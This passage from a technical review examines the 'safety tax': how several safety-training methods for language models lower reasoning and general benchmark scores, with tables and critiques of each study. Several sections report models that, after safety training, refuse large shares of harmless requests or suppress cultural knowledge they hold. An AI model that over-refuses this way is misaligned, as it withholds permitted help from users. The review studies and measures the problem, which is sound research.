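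Rewriting made the loss smaller in every case, but a loss of 8 to 16 points remained. For DirectRefusal, the rewritten data also lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's safety score from 91.6 to 82.0 on WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. Some of the recovered accuracy may have come from this reduction in safety. The R1-ACT result is the most convincing, because rewriting recovered 21 points of accuracy while the safety score stayed the same.

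The R1-ACT result also suggests that missing reasoning isn't the whole problem, since R1-ACT contains written reasoning but in its original form did nearly as much damage as DirectRefusal. However, rewriting the data doesn't separate the effect of familiar wording from that of length. A reasoning model that restates "I should not answer this question!" in its own words will probably write something longer, so the rewritten DirectRefusal data may help because it teaches the model to keep thinking.

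Xie and colleagues also varied how much of the data the model rewrote. With 600 DirectRefusal examples, accuracy rose from 29.0 percent when all were original to 66.4 percent when all were rewritten. In a separate series using only original data, accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent as the number of examples grew from 100 to 600. Both series appear to include the same condition, 600 original examples, but their results for it differ by more than 12 points. Rewriting has a larger effect than that, but given this gap, differences of a few points between single runs are weak evidence.

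Results also vary between papers. Training s1.1-32B on the original DirectRefusal data lowered its MATH500 score by 43 points in Huang and colleagues' experiment and by 18 in Xie and colleagues', although both used the same learning rate and number of passes. Part of the difference could come from testing, because Xie and colleagues cut answers off at 5,000 tokens, which can lower the score of a model that reasons at length. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 before any safety training, half the score of the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the limit lowered the starting score, the true loss from safety training could be larger than the table shows.

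The loss disappeared in one variant, where the researchers used QLoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of updating all the weights. With rewritten data, s1.1-7B then averaged 59.2 on reasoning and 98.7 on safety. With the original data, the same method left safety at its starting value of 38.3, so there is no equally safe model to compare with the one trained on rewritten data. Still, a large gain in safety with no measured loss is striking and worth repeating on larger models.

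Teaching a model to refuse seems to take very little training. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised s1.1-7B's safety score from 38.3 to 89.3, and a thousand raised it to 99.5. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could already recognize harmful requests and only needed a little training to refuse them. But the model trained on ten examples also refused about half of the harmless requests in XSTest.

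If the model already has this knowledge, it can also write its own safety data. ThinkSafe (Lee et al., 2026) instructs the target model to refuse harmful requests and keeps the responses that a safety classifier accepts. It then removes the instruction and trains the model on those responses, along with the model's normal answers to harmless requests.

Chen and colleagues tested ThinkSafe on their four models and found essentially no loss in reasoning. The largest drop was 0.1 points, and the two Qwen3 models each gained more than 2 points. ThinkSafe also made those two models much safer than STAR-1 did. But on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, where STAR-1 lowered reasoning by 3.2 points, the ThinkSafe version gave harmful responses to 27 percent of the requests in StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, compared with 4 percent for STAR-1. We can't tell how much of ThinkSafe's reasoning advantage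 on that model came from weaker safety training.

### Reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning differs from both approaches because the model learns from scores on its own responses instead of imitating set text. In principle, it can learn to refuse harmful requests while mostly keeping its usual way of reasoning.

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared the two methods using the same STAR-1 prompts. In its reinforcement learning runs, a reward model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought. The paper tested safety with AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, and AIR-Bench, which covers risks named in regulations and company policies. The reasoning column below is the average score on GPQA, MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests.

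| Model | Training | Reasoning | AttaQ (higher is safer) | AIR-Bench (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 54.5 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| | Supervised, STAR-1 | 54.5 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 55.9 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 67.7 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| | Supervised, STAR-1 | 68.1 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 68.5 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

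Reinforcement learning caused no loss in capability on average, and its models were somewhat safer than those from supervised fine-tuning, so it didn't avoid a loss by achieving less safety. But supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1 caused no average loss either, which makes this a weak test of whether reinforcement learning removes the alignment tax. The clear losses came from supervised fine-tuning on other datasets. R2D-R1, a larger set of safety reasoning, lowered Qwen3-8B's score by nearly 8 points. SafeChain lowered it by 3 points and made the model less safe on both tests.

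Jia and colleagues also suggest why fine-tuning might hurt reasoning. They looked at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a model often reconsiders its approach, and measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities there. Entropy is high when several continuations are reasonably likely and low when one is nearly certain. On AIME 2024 problems, entropy fell from 3.12 to 2.73 bits after supervised fine-tuning but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. They conclude that fine-tuning makes the model explore fewer solutions. That's plausible, but the fine-tuned model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was slightly higher than the original's (46.9 against 46.3 percent), so the narrower exploration did no visible harm on that test.

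They report no test of over-refusal. AIR-Bench counts refusals as safe, so a model that refused too much would do well on it.

Chen and colleagues did test for over-refusal, and their results for reinforcement learning are less favourable. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training. For each request, the model writes a group of responses, and training compares each response's reward with the rest of the group:

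advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. If all the responses are unsafe and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to be safe. For a model that responds safely with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses contains both safe and unsafe ones is

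1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With p = 0.5 and eight responses, this probability is over 99 percent, but with p = 0.05 it is only 34 percent. Training therefore gives less guidance on the requests where the model most needs to improve.

Their own method, Beacon, adds safe reference responses for harmful requests, so the model can learn from them even when all its own attempts are unsafe. On harmless requests, the reward also includes usefulness, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to its old behaviour. The penalty doesn't apply to harmful requests, because the model's behaviour on those is supposed to change. The table gives average accuracy over AIME 2024, GPQA, MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

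| Model | Before | ThinkSafe | Plain GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 69.2 | 69.6 | 67.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 67.7 | 67.6 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

With plain GRPO, the last model lost more than 4 points and refused a quarter of XSTest's harmless requests, so reinforcement learning doesn't automatically avoid the alignment tax. With Beacon, none of the four models lost capability, each refused about 1 percent of harmless requests or fewer, and each got its best average safety score. Beacon's designers ran these tests themselves. Beacon also uses ThinkSafe's responses as its safe references, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the results.

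### Correcting the model as it writes

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that a second cause of the tax remains even when the model writes its own training data. The model generates ThinkSafe's examples, but they are fixed before training starts. Supervised fine-tuning also weights every token equally, although the decision to refuse usually depends on only a few tokens near the beginning.

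Fu and colleagues measured how much a safety instruction in the prompt changed Qwen3-0.6B's next-token probabilities over the model's own responses to 500 harmful requests. The difference was greatest in the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was also large at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". Training a model to reproduce a whole response also changes its predictions for hundreds of tokens that have little to do with safety, and they think this disturbs reasoning.

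In their method, OPSA, the frozen copy with the safety instruction acts as a teacher. The student, which doesn't see the instruction, writes a response, and at each token training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's:

loss = sum over tokens of KL( teacher, given instruction, request and response so far ‖ student, given request and response so far )

Where the teacher and the model already agree, the KL divergence between them is close to zero, so training barely changes the model. The experiments also include the divergence in the opposite direction, with equal weight. For harmless requests, the teacher gets a different instruction that encourages it to help, which should limit over-refusal.

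The method depends on the teacher being safer than the student. The researchers wrote 30 candidate instructions and chose the one with the highest teacher flip rate, which is the share of unsafe responses that an instruction turns into safe ones. When they trained three models with three instructions each, with flip rates from 9 to 78 percent, a higher rate always produced a less harmful model.

OPSA achieved a better balance of safety and reasoning than ThinkSafe and SafeChain on five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Its largest advantages were 8.85 points on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 on Qwen3-0.6B. This is one of the better-controlled comparisons, because all methods used SafeChain's prompts and updated all the weights. But OPSA still differs in several ways at once, since it trains on fresh responses, learns from the teacher's full probabilities instead of single tokens,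 and uses a specially selected instruction. The paper claims a better trade-off, not that there is no loss.

A follow-up, *EOPSA* (2026), suggests that even this method causes some unwanted change. It reports that about 8 percent of tokens account for 80 percent of the training signal in this kind of self-distillation. Much of the rest reflects differences in style that are unrelated to safety and can distort general abilities, so *EOPSA* trains only on the tokens that matter for safety.

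### Adding reasoning problems to the safety training

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, make the strongest claim, that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. After supervised fine-tuning on 100 examples, they use GRPO with four rewards for harmful requests. The rewards favour reasoning that assesses whether the request is safe, responses that contain nothing harmful, answers that agree with the reasoning, and refusals that offer something useful. The same training includes mathematics, programming and general reasoning problems, and gradient projection adjusts each safety update where it conflicts with reasoning.

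Average scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge changed little. They went from 45.94 to 47.39 for a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.50 to 64.82 for one with 7 billion, and from 73.35 to 73.84 for one with 14 billion. Although its average changed little, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, falling from 39.76 to 33.73. The researchers also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score fell from 86.63 to 85.29 on MMLU, the only general test in the main comparison at that size.

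Sun, Liu and colleagues' method left the 7-billion-parameter model safer and more capable than ordinary GRPO or PPO with a single reward for safety, which lowered its scores by between 3 and 4 points on average. Some of that advantage comes from the reasoning problems. Without them, the model scored 90.60 on MATH500 and 30.13 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 93.06 and 33.73 for the full method.

Mixing reasoning problems into safety training makes "no loss" harder to interpret, since gains from practice on mathematics and code may hide a loss from the safety training. The right baseline is a copy of the model trained on the same reasoning problems without any safety data. In their mathematical argument, Sun, Liu and colleagues compare each update with one based on reasoning data alone, but their main results compare the finished model with the original. The choice of baseline may not matter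 much to a developer who only wants a safe model that still reasons well, because mixing in reasoning problems is a good remedy, but it does matter for estimating how much safety training reduces capability.

Safety training also made the model refuse many harmless requests. The researchers trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, one with additional harmless requests to discourage needless refusals and one without. The version without them refused 47.67 percent of harmless requests, averaged over three tests, compared with 4.67 percent for the original model. This version's safety scores match those in the main results, so the claim of unchanged reasoning appears to rest on it. The additional data reduced the refusal rate to 22.33 percent and lowered the average safety score on two tests from 98.99 to 96.05. The reduced refusal rate is still almost five times that of the original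 model, and the tests of mathematics and programming do not measure this change.

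## Methods that keep the safety update away from other abilities

*SAVeR²* combined gradient projection with extra reasoning problems, so its results can't show how well projection works on its own. Two other methods rely almost entirely on projection. At each training step, they remove the part of the safety update that would change performance on general tasks. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small addition to the model, may have a similar effect without any general data.

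### The projection step

A gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which a loss rises as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss by taking a small step in the opposite direction, but the same step also changes other losses. For a loss that measures general ability,

change in capability loss ≈ capability gradient · step

where the dot stands for the dot product. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope over the length of the step.

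Suppose a model has two parameters, and its capability gradient is (1, 0) and its safety gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). An ordinary safety step is the safety gradient multiplied by −η, where η is the learning rate. Projection first removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along the capability gradient, which leaves (0, 0.8).

| | Step | Change in capability loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
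| Ordinary | (0.6η, −0.8η) | +0.6η | −1.00η |
| Projected | (0, −0.8η) | 0 | −0.64η |

Projection removes the first-order capability loss, but the same learning rate now yields only 64 percent of the original safety gain. Recovering the full gain takes a learning rate about 1.56 times as high, or more steps. Projection therefore reduces the safety gain or lengthens training, by an amount that depends on the angle between the two gradients. If the safety gradient were (−1, 0), projection would reduce it to zero and the model would learn nothing about safety.

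Projection also removes changes that would have improved capability. With a safety gradient of (0.6, 0.8), the ordinary step would lower both losses, but the projected step would lower only the safety loss. Both methods below apply the projection even in this case.

Real losses are curved, which limits how well projection protects capability. Suppose the capability loss is x + 2y², which has gradient (1, 0) at the starting point (0, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, the projected step raises this loss by 0.013, compared with 0.073 for the ordinary step. With a learning rate of 1, the projected step raises it by 1.28. After the smaller step, the capability gradient is already (1, −0.32), so the next projection should use the updated gradient.

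### Protecting gradients from general data

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues apply this rule to full-sized language models. Their method, OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment), needs only 400 general examples, 200 of helpful answers from a dataset called UltraFeedback and 200 of truthful answers from one called HaluEval. At regular intervals, it computes one gradient for each set. It scales the first to length 1, subtracts from the second whatever overlaps with the first, and scales the remainder to length 1 as well. With these two vectors as the columns of a matrix U, each safety gradient g becomes

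projected g = g − U(Uᵀg)

The protected subspace has just two dimensions, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Sun and colleagues prove that the projected direction lowers the safety loss fastest among all directions that leave both reference losses unchanged to first order. They state that this result is local, concerns only the chosen losses, and doesn't guarantee any benchmark score.

They trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, using supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), or both in sequence. DPO learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. In the table, StrongReject measures resistance to disguised harmful requests, IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. Higher scores are better on all four tests.

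| Model | Training | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 44.83 | 64.33 | 73.50 | 3.33 |
| | Supervised | 90.48 | 57.30 | 72.00 | 0.79 |
| | Supervised, projected | 87.37 | 63.03 | 73.21 | 3.61 |
| | DPO | 63.60 | 63.22 | 73.43 | 1.57 |
| | DPO, projected | 72.64 | 63.40 | 72.79 | 3.35 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 56.59 | 67.28 | 71.07 | 1.90 |
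| | Supervised | 97.27 | 57.12 | 70.00 | 0.72 |
| | Supervised, projected | 94.81 | 60.26 | 70.93 | 2.88 |
| | DPO | 97.66 | 41.22 | 66.21 | 0.25 |
| | DPO, projected | 85.89 | 63.77 | 71.57 | 3.05 |

Projection reduced safety in three of the four comparisons. The drop was clearest for Llama with DPO, where projection restored 22.5 points on IFEval but lowered the StrongReject score by nearly 12. The exception was Qwen with DPO, which became safer with projection, a result the two-parameter example doesn't predict. Projection also doesn't always remove the whole tax, since Llama recovered only 3 of the 10 IFEval points it had lost in supervised training.

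Sun and colleagues did not test a separate KL penalty. The DPO rows are the closest substitute, because DPO's loss function derives from a reward with a KL penalty.

The paper's headline figure, an "average gain" over ten tests, should be read with caution. It is the mean percentage change from the original model's scores. For Qwen trained with both methods in sequence, projection raised it from 33.98 to 42.74. Most of that increase comes from SimpleQA, where the score rose from 0.53 to 3.03 percent. Because the original model scored only 3.33 percent, that small change adds 7.5 points to the average gain. On MMLU, the projected model scored lower than the ordinary one (70.64 against 72.14). The paper has no error bars, and it reports two scores almost 3 points apart for what appears to be the same model on HHH, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

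The experiments confirm that the protection is local. Sun and colleagues normally recomputed the reference gradients every 30 steps in supervised training and every 5 in DPO. When they computed the gradients only once, Qwen's SimpleQA score after supervised training was 1.02, barely better than with no projection.

Projection lengthened supervised training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes because the gradients have to be recomputed. Mixing in 10,000 general examples instead took over 4 hours and, for Qwen, gave worse results on both StrongReject (70.38) and IFEval (53.42).

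### Keeping each layer's outputs the same

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect what each layer computes on general text. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a weight matrix W by vectors of internal activations. Their method, NSPO, runs the original model on 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks. It collects the vectors that reach each weight matrix, one per token, as the columns of a matrix K. If a safety update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

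(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

and the layer gives the same outputs on those examples as before. Such updates lie in what Niu and colleagues call the null space of K.

This equation holds for steps of any size, unlike OGPSA's protection. Suppose a weight matrix has a single row, its safety gradient is (−0.6, 0.8), and the general input is (1, 0). Removing the gradient's component along that input gives the step (0, −0.8η), whose dot product with the input is zero for any learning rate η. If the equation holds for every updated matrix, each layer passes the same values to the next as before, and the model's predictions on the protected examples don't change.

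K is too large to handle directly, so NSPO works with KKᵀ, a much smaller square matrix with the same null space. The eigenvectors of KKᵀ are perpendicular directions among the layer's possible inputs, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the general examples use that direction. NSPO keeps only the directions with eigenvalues of 0.0005 or less, places them in the columns of a matrix Û, and computes

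projected gradient = gradient × ÛÛᵀ

Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the protection is approximate. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's gradient separately, so even a projected gradient can produce an update that moves parameters along the protected directions.

Niu and colleagues also prove that a small enough projected step will not make the safety objective worse. The dot product of the original and projected gradients equals the squared length of the projected gradient (0.64 in the two-parameter example), which can't be negative. But it can be zero, so the proof doesn't guarantee any progress on safety.

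They trained two models with GRPO, using a safety classifier's judgments as the reward. The table compares NSPO with DPO trained on safety labels and with W-DOOR, which teaches refusals while training the model away from harmful answers. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores are the percentage of responses that are harmful, so lower is safer. The AlpacaEval score is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of Alpaca-7B, an older model.

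| Model | Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | None | 7.50 | 34.15 | 75.44 | 63.79 | 96.15 |
| | DPO | 5.67 | 14.83 | 62.55 | 57.78 | 93.60 |
| | W-DOOR | 2.81 | 30.46 | 71.11 | 62.50 | 91.61 |
| | NSPO | 0.18 | 16.81 | 76.42 | 63.64 | 93.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 13.83 | 41.88 | 81.65 | 71.71 | 94.35 |
| | DPO | 18.33 | 40.91 | 80.67 | 71.35 | 94.47 |
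| | W-DOOR | 0.51 | 15.00 | 57.85 | 70.25 | 75.96 |
| | NSPO | 0.50 | 19.54 | 81.96 | 71.74 | 94.33 |

The most informative comparison is with W-DOOR on Qwen. NSPO and W-DOOR made the model about equally safe on HarmBench, but W-DOOR lowered its GSM8K score by almost 24 points, while NSPO did not lower it. Niu and colleagues claim that NSPO improves safety "without sacrificing accuracy on general tasks". That is fair for Qwen, where no general score fell by more than 0.04 points, but Llama lost nearly 3 points on AlpacaEval and smaller amounts on four of the other six general tests.

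In a comparison with NSPO, ordinary GRPO without a KL penalty made the models safe but lowered their general scores considerably. Adding the penalty prevented most of that loss, but also most of the safety improvement. NSPO, which has no KL penalty, did well on both safety and general ability. It was also faster than GRPO with the penalty, taking 102 seconds per step on Qwen compared with 129.

This is good evidence against the penalty the paper used, but the paper appears to test only one strength. It also reports that strength inconsistently, as 0.1 in the text and 0.001 in the list of settings. A fair comparison would try a range of strengths and check whether any matched NSPO on both safety and general ability.

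NSPO also has this trade-off, because protecting more examples leaves fewer directions free for safety training. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of protected examples from about 500 to 2,000, average general scores rose and average safety fell.

### Low-rank safety training

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the update without using any general data. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the layer then uses W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Xie and colleagues used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory, and measured no loss in general capability.

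In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse 4,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. They compared LoRA with updating all the weights, both with safety data alone and with 12,000 general examples mixed in. The WildJailbreak column shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH500 |
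|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.20 |
| | All weights, safety data | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.40 |
| | All weights, mixed data | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.40 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.20 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.80 |
| | All weights, safety data | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.60 |
| | All weights, mixed data | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.00 |
| | LoRA, safety data | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.60 |

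LoRA gave up a little safety compared with training all the weights on safety data, and kept nearly all of the measured ability. On a third model, Mistral-7B, it lost about 3.5 points on MMLU. (Llama's MMLU score of 9.34 is far below the 25 percent that guessing would give. Mou and colleagues found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests.)

Their explanation is that LoRA puts safety into a subspace almost perpendicular to the one the model already uses. They compared the eight main input directions of the original weight matrix with those of the update and measured the largest overlap between the two sets, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). It was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for training all the weights.

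A low overlap is weak evidence of separation, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.016. The measurement also ignores the thousands of directions that the original matrix uses besides its main eight.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tests this more directly by removing the part of a LoRA update that lay along the main directions of the original weights. Safety scores fell, though they should have changed little if safety occupied a separate subspace. Scaling up the rest of the update compensated, much as a higher learning rate does in the two-parameter example. The best resulting model beat ordinary LoRA on both safety and reasoning, but the improvement was not consistent.

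LoRA's low tax may also depend on which abilities researchers test. Sun and colleagues used LoRA as a baseline on the same Qwen and Llama models. After supervised safety training, MMLU fell by only 2 points in both models, but IFEval fell by 13 points in Qwen and 16 in Llama, more than when they trained all the weights. Mou and colleagues did not report IFEval. Sun and colleagues also trained differently, making three passes over 10,000 examples, so the choice of tests may not explain the whole disagreement.

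### Abilities outside the protected data

The proofs for OGPSA and NSPO cover only the general examples each method uses. Abilities those examples don't represent could still decline, and both papers include some evidence on whether they do.

Niu and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with general examples from one field at a time. When they used only code examples, GSM8K and MATH scores did not fall, but the AlpacaEval score fell by 2 points. When they used only mathematics examples, the programming score did not fall. Code, mathematics and ordinary prose probably use many of the same input directions, so protecting one also protects much of the others.

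A harder test leaves out an ability that ordinary safety training damages. Sun and colleagues left out SimpleQA, on which safety training lowered Qwen's score from 3.33 to 0.79.

| General data used for protection | SimpleQA after supervised safety training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| UltraFeedback (helpful answers) | 1.16 |
| HaluEval (truthful answers) | 3.70 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.44 |

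Protecting only helpfulness left most of the loss, so an ability outside the protected data can fall. But protecting school mathematics (GSM8K) preserved factual recall almost as well as protecting truthful answers (HaluEval) did, which is odd if each reference gradient protects its own subject. Both datasets consist largely of questions with definite answers, so the gradients may be protecting the habit of giving a definite answer rather than any particular knowledge.

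Sun and colleagues also tested mathematics using their standard protected data. Projection raised the GSM8K score from 89.61 to 90.83 after supervised training and changed the AIME scores by less than one problem. They don't report mathematics scores from before safety training, so we can't tell whether there was a loss to prevent.

The most important gap is over-refusal, which none of the main results for OGPSA, NSPO or Mou and colleagues' LoRA models measure. Sun and colleagues use XSTest, but only its harmful requests, for which refusing counts as success. A thousand ordinary questions about mathematics, code and common sense are unlikely to include many like "How do I kill a Python process?" Safety training is especially likely to change how a model answers such questions, and neither projection method protects those answers unless the developer adds similar questions to the general data.

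## Whether a lower score means lost ability, refusal or a broken format

Most benchmarks give a model no credit for a wrong answer, a refusal, or a correct answer in a form that the scoring program can't read. All three lower the score by the same amount, but they call for different fixes. More training in algebra may help a model that has lost some of its ability to do it, but it won't help a model that can still do algebra and refuses to. If the scoring program is at fault, the model may not need to change.

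### Refusals and knowledge of other cultures

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested whether models know the answers to questions they refuse. They put 864 questions from two opinion surveys to 26 models and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 47 questions as benign, such as how important family is, and 29 as sensitive because safety training often targets their subjects, which include domestic violence, religious tolerance and the acceptance of gay people. The other 788 fell in between.

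Their safety tax is a difference between two refusal rates:

safety tax = refusal rate on sensitive questions − refusal rate on benign questions

Unlike the usual calculation, this one involves no earlier version of the model and no measure of ability. The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9 percent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 percent of the benign ones, a tax of 11.5 percentage points. Accuracy is a separate measure and covers only the questions that a model answers:

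accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − average human answer| / (highest option − lowest option)

If people in a country average 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, its accuracy is 1 − 1.2/3, or 0.6.

On the sensitive questions, accuracy averaged about 0.48 for three pretrained models and 0.66 for 17 fully trained ones. Because the groups are so uneven in size, successive versions of a single model are a better guide. The table shows these for OLMo-3 32B, an openly available model.

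| Version of OLMo-3 32B | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

A pretrained model hasn't learned to refuse, so its 20.5 percent is probably mostly text that never reaches an answer. After supervised fine-tuning, refusals almost quadrupled while accuracy rose. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that alignment training blocks the model's knowledge without erasing it, and call this the alignment veto.

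A model that refuses hard questions looks more accurate, because the accuracy figures cover only the questions it answers. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on each of 60 easy questions and 0.4 on each of 40 hard ones, for an average of 0.64. If it later refuses 30 of the hard questions, its average on the remaining 70 is 0.74, even though its answers to those 70 are the same.

Selection could explain all of OLMo's improvement in accuracy, from 0.599 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.667 in the final version. The final version refused an additional 26.4 percent of the questions. If the fine-tuned version had averaged 0.43 on those, a plausible score for harder questions, dropping them would be enough to raise its accuracy to 0.667.

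The earlier improvement, from 0.477 to 0.599, is better supported. The fine-tuned version answered more questions than the pretrained one, but even perfect scores on the additional questions would have raised the average only to about 0.54.

Zahraei and colleagues checked for selection in the smaller OLMo-3 7B by comparing only questions that all four versions answered. Accuracy still rose, from 0.513 for the pretrained version to 0.581 after DPO. This is good evidence that training didn't damage the model's knowledge on those questions. But the check leaves out every question that any version refused, where lost knowledge is hardest to rule out.

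For the refused questions, the researchers looked at the probabilities a model gave to the survey's answer options as it began to refuse. The probability-weighted average of those options had an accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. If the models had lost the relevant knowledge, accuracy should have been lower on the refused questions.

However, this comparison also involves different sets of questions, and the refused ones may have been easier to predict. The difference in average accuracy disappeared when the researchers used a broader group of 222 sensitive questions, but results for the refused questions were still closer to the human data on a measure that compares the whole spread of answers.

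Changing a model's internal activations as it writes gives stronger evidence. With this method, the researchers could move a model's refusal rate from 0 to 100 percent. When they suppressed refusal, the model gave the answer that its probabilities had already favoured.

Rewording the question is a simpler test, because a model that can answer the reworded version can't have lost the knowledge. The 26 models refused 24.1 percent of the sensitive questions on average when asked to imagine being from a given country, and 17.6 percent when asked how an average person from that country would answer. They were also slightly more accurate with the second wording.

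Refusal explains only some of the poor results. Models often refused 11 of the 29 sensitive questions but were fairly accurate when they did answer. They answered another nine readily but inaccurately. Most of those nine were about gender equality, and the models seem to have a mistaken picture of public opinion on them that rewording won't fix. The models did well on the remaining nine.

Selective refusal also complicates the comparison between countries. Palestine had both the highest accuracy on sensitive questions (0.73) and the highest refusal rate (35 percent). Zahraei and colleagues interpret this as a sign of suppressed knowledge, but the same pattern would appear if models refused the questions about Palestine that they would have got wrong.

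The refusal rates contain errors. Three people reviewed 500 responses that an automatic judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27 percent contained an answer. For example, a response might state that the model had no data and then continue, "if I had to estimate, I would say 3". Correcting the labels lowered the average tax across all 26 models from 7.3 to 6.2 points. For FANAR-1.9B, a small Arabic model that tends to produce rambling answers, the tax fell from 20.5 points to 1.9, so nearly all of its apparent over-caution came from the form of its answers.

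Parameter count did not predict the tax across 17 models. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.169 (p = 0.517). That result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.4 to 0.6, so 17 models are too few to rule out an effect of size, although the paper concludes that there is none. In the OLMo-3 family, the tax was 25.3 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 9.8 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The paper also concludes that the training recipe matters, which is likely, since GPT-5 combined a tax near zero with the highest accuracy on sensitive questions.

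### Less useful answers to harmless requests

Over-refusal makes a model less useful even when it has lost no knowledge, since refusing to help with a Python process is as useless to the user as a wrong answer. Refusal rates don't count milder cases where the model complies but leaves out useful detail.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured both together and compared the loss across languages. They took 300 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from XSTest, a similar collection called OR-Bench, and OR-Bench's hardest subset. They had GPT-4o translate the prompts from English. The baseline for each of four models was a copy of the model with refusal removed. GPT-5-mini then judged which of the two gave the more helpful answer to each prompt. The measure is

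safety cost = percentage of comparisons that the copy without refusal wins

Fifty percent means the judge rated the original and the copy equally helpful overall. The table shows averages across the three sets of prompts, and Qwen3 ran without extended reasoning.

| Language | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 55.6 |
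| Vietnamese | 51.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 44.1 |
| Korean | 53.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 43.8 |
| Thai | 48.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 45.0 |

Yoon and colleagues found that Gemma-3's and Qwen2.5's scores dropped an average of 19.3 and 10.9 points more, respectively, in the other five languages than in English. Llama's differences are small enough to be chance, and Qwen3's scores dropped most in English. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the drop is consistently larger for speakers of other languages.

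The paper attributes Qwen3's result to safety training that fails to take effect in other languages, but its figures offer little support for this explanation. Qwen3 gave unsafe responses to between 3 and 10 percent of harmful requests in every language, including English, while the copy without refusal did so at least 75 percent of the time.

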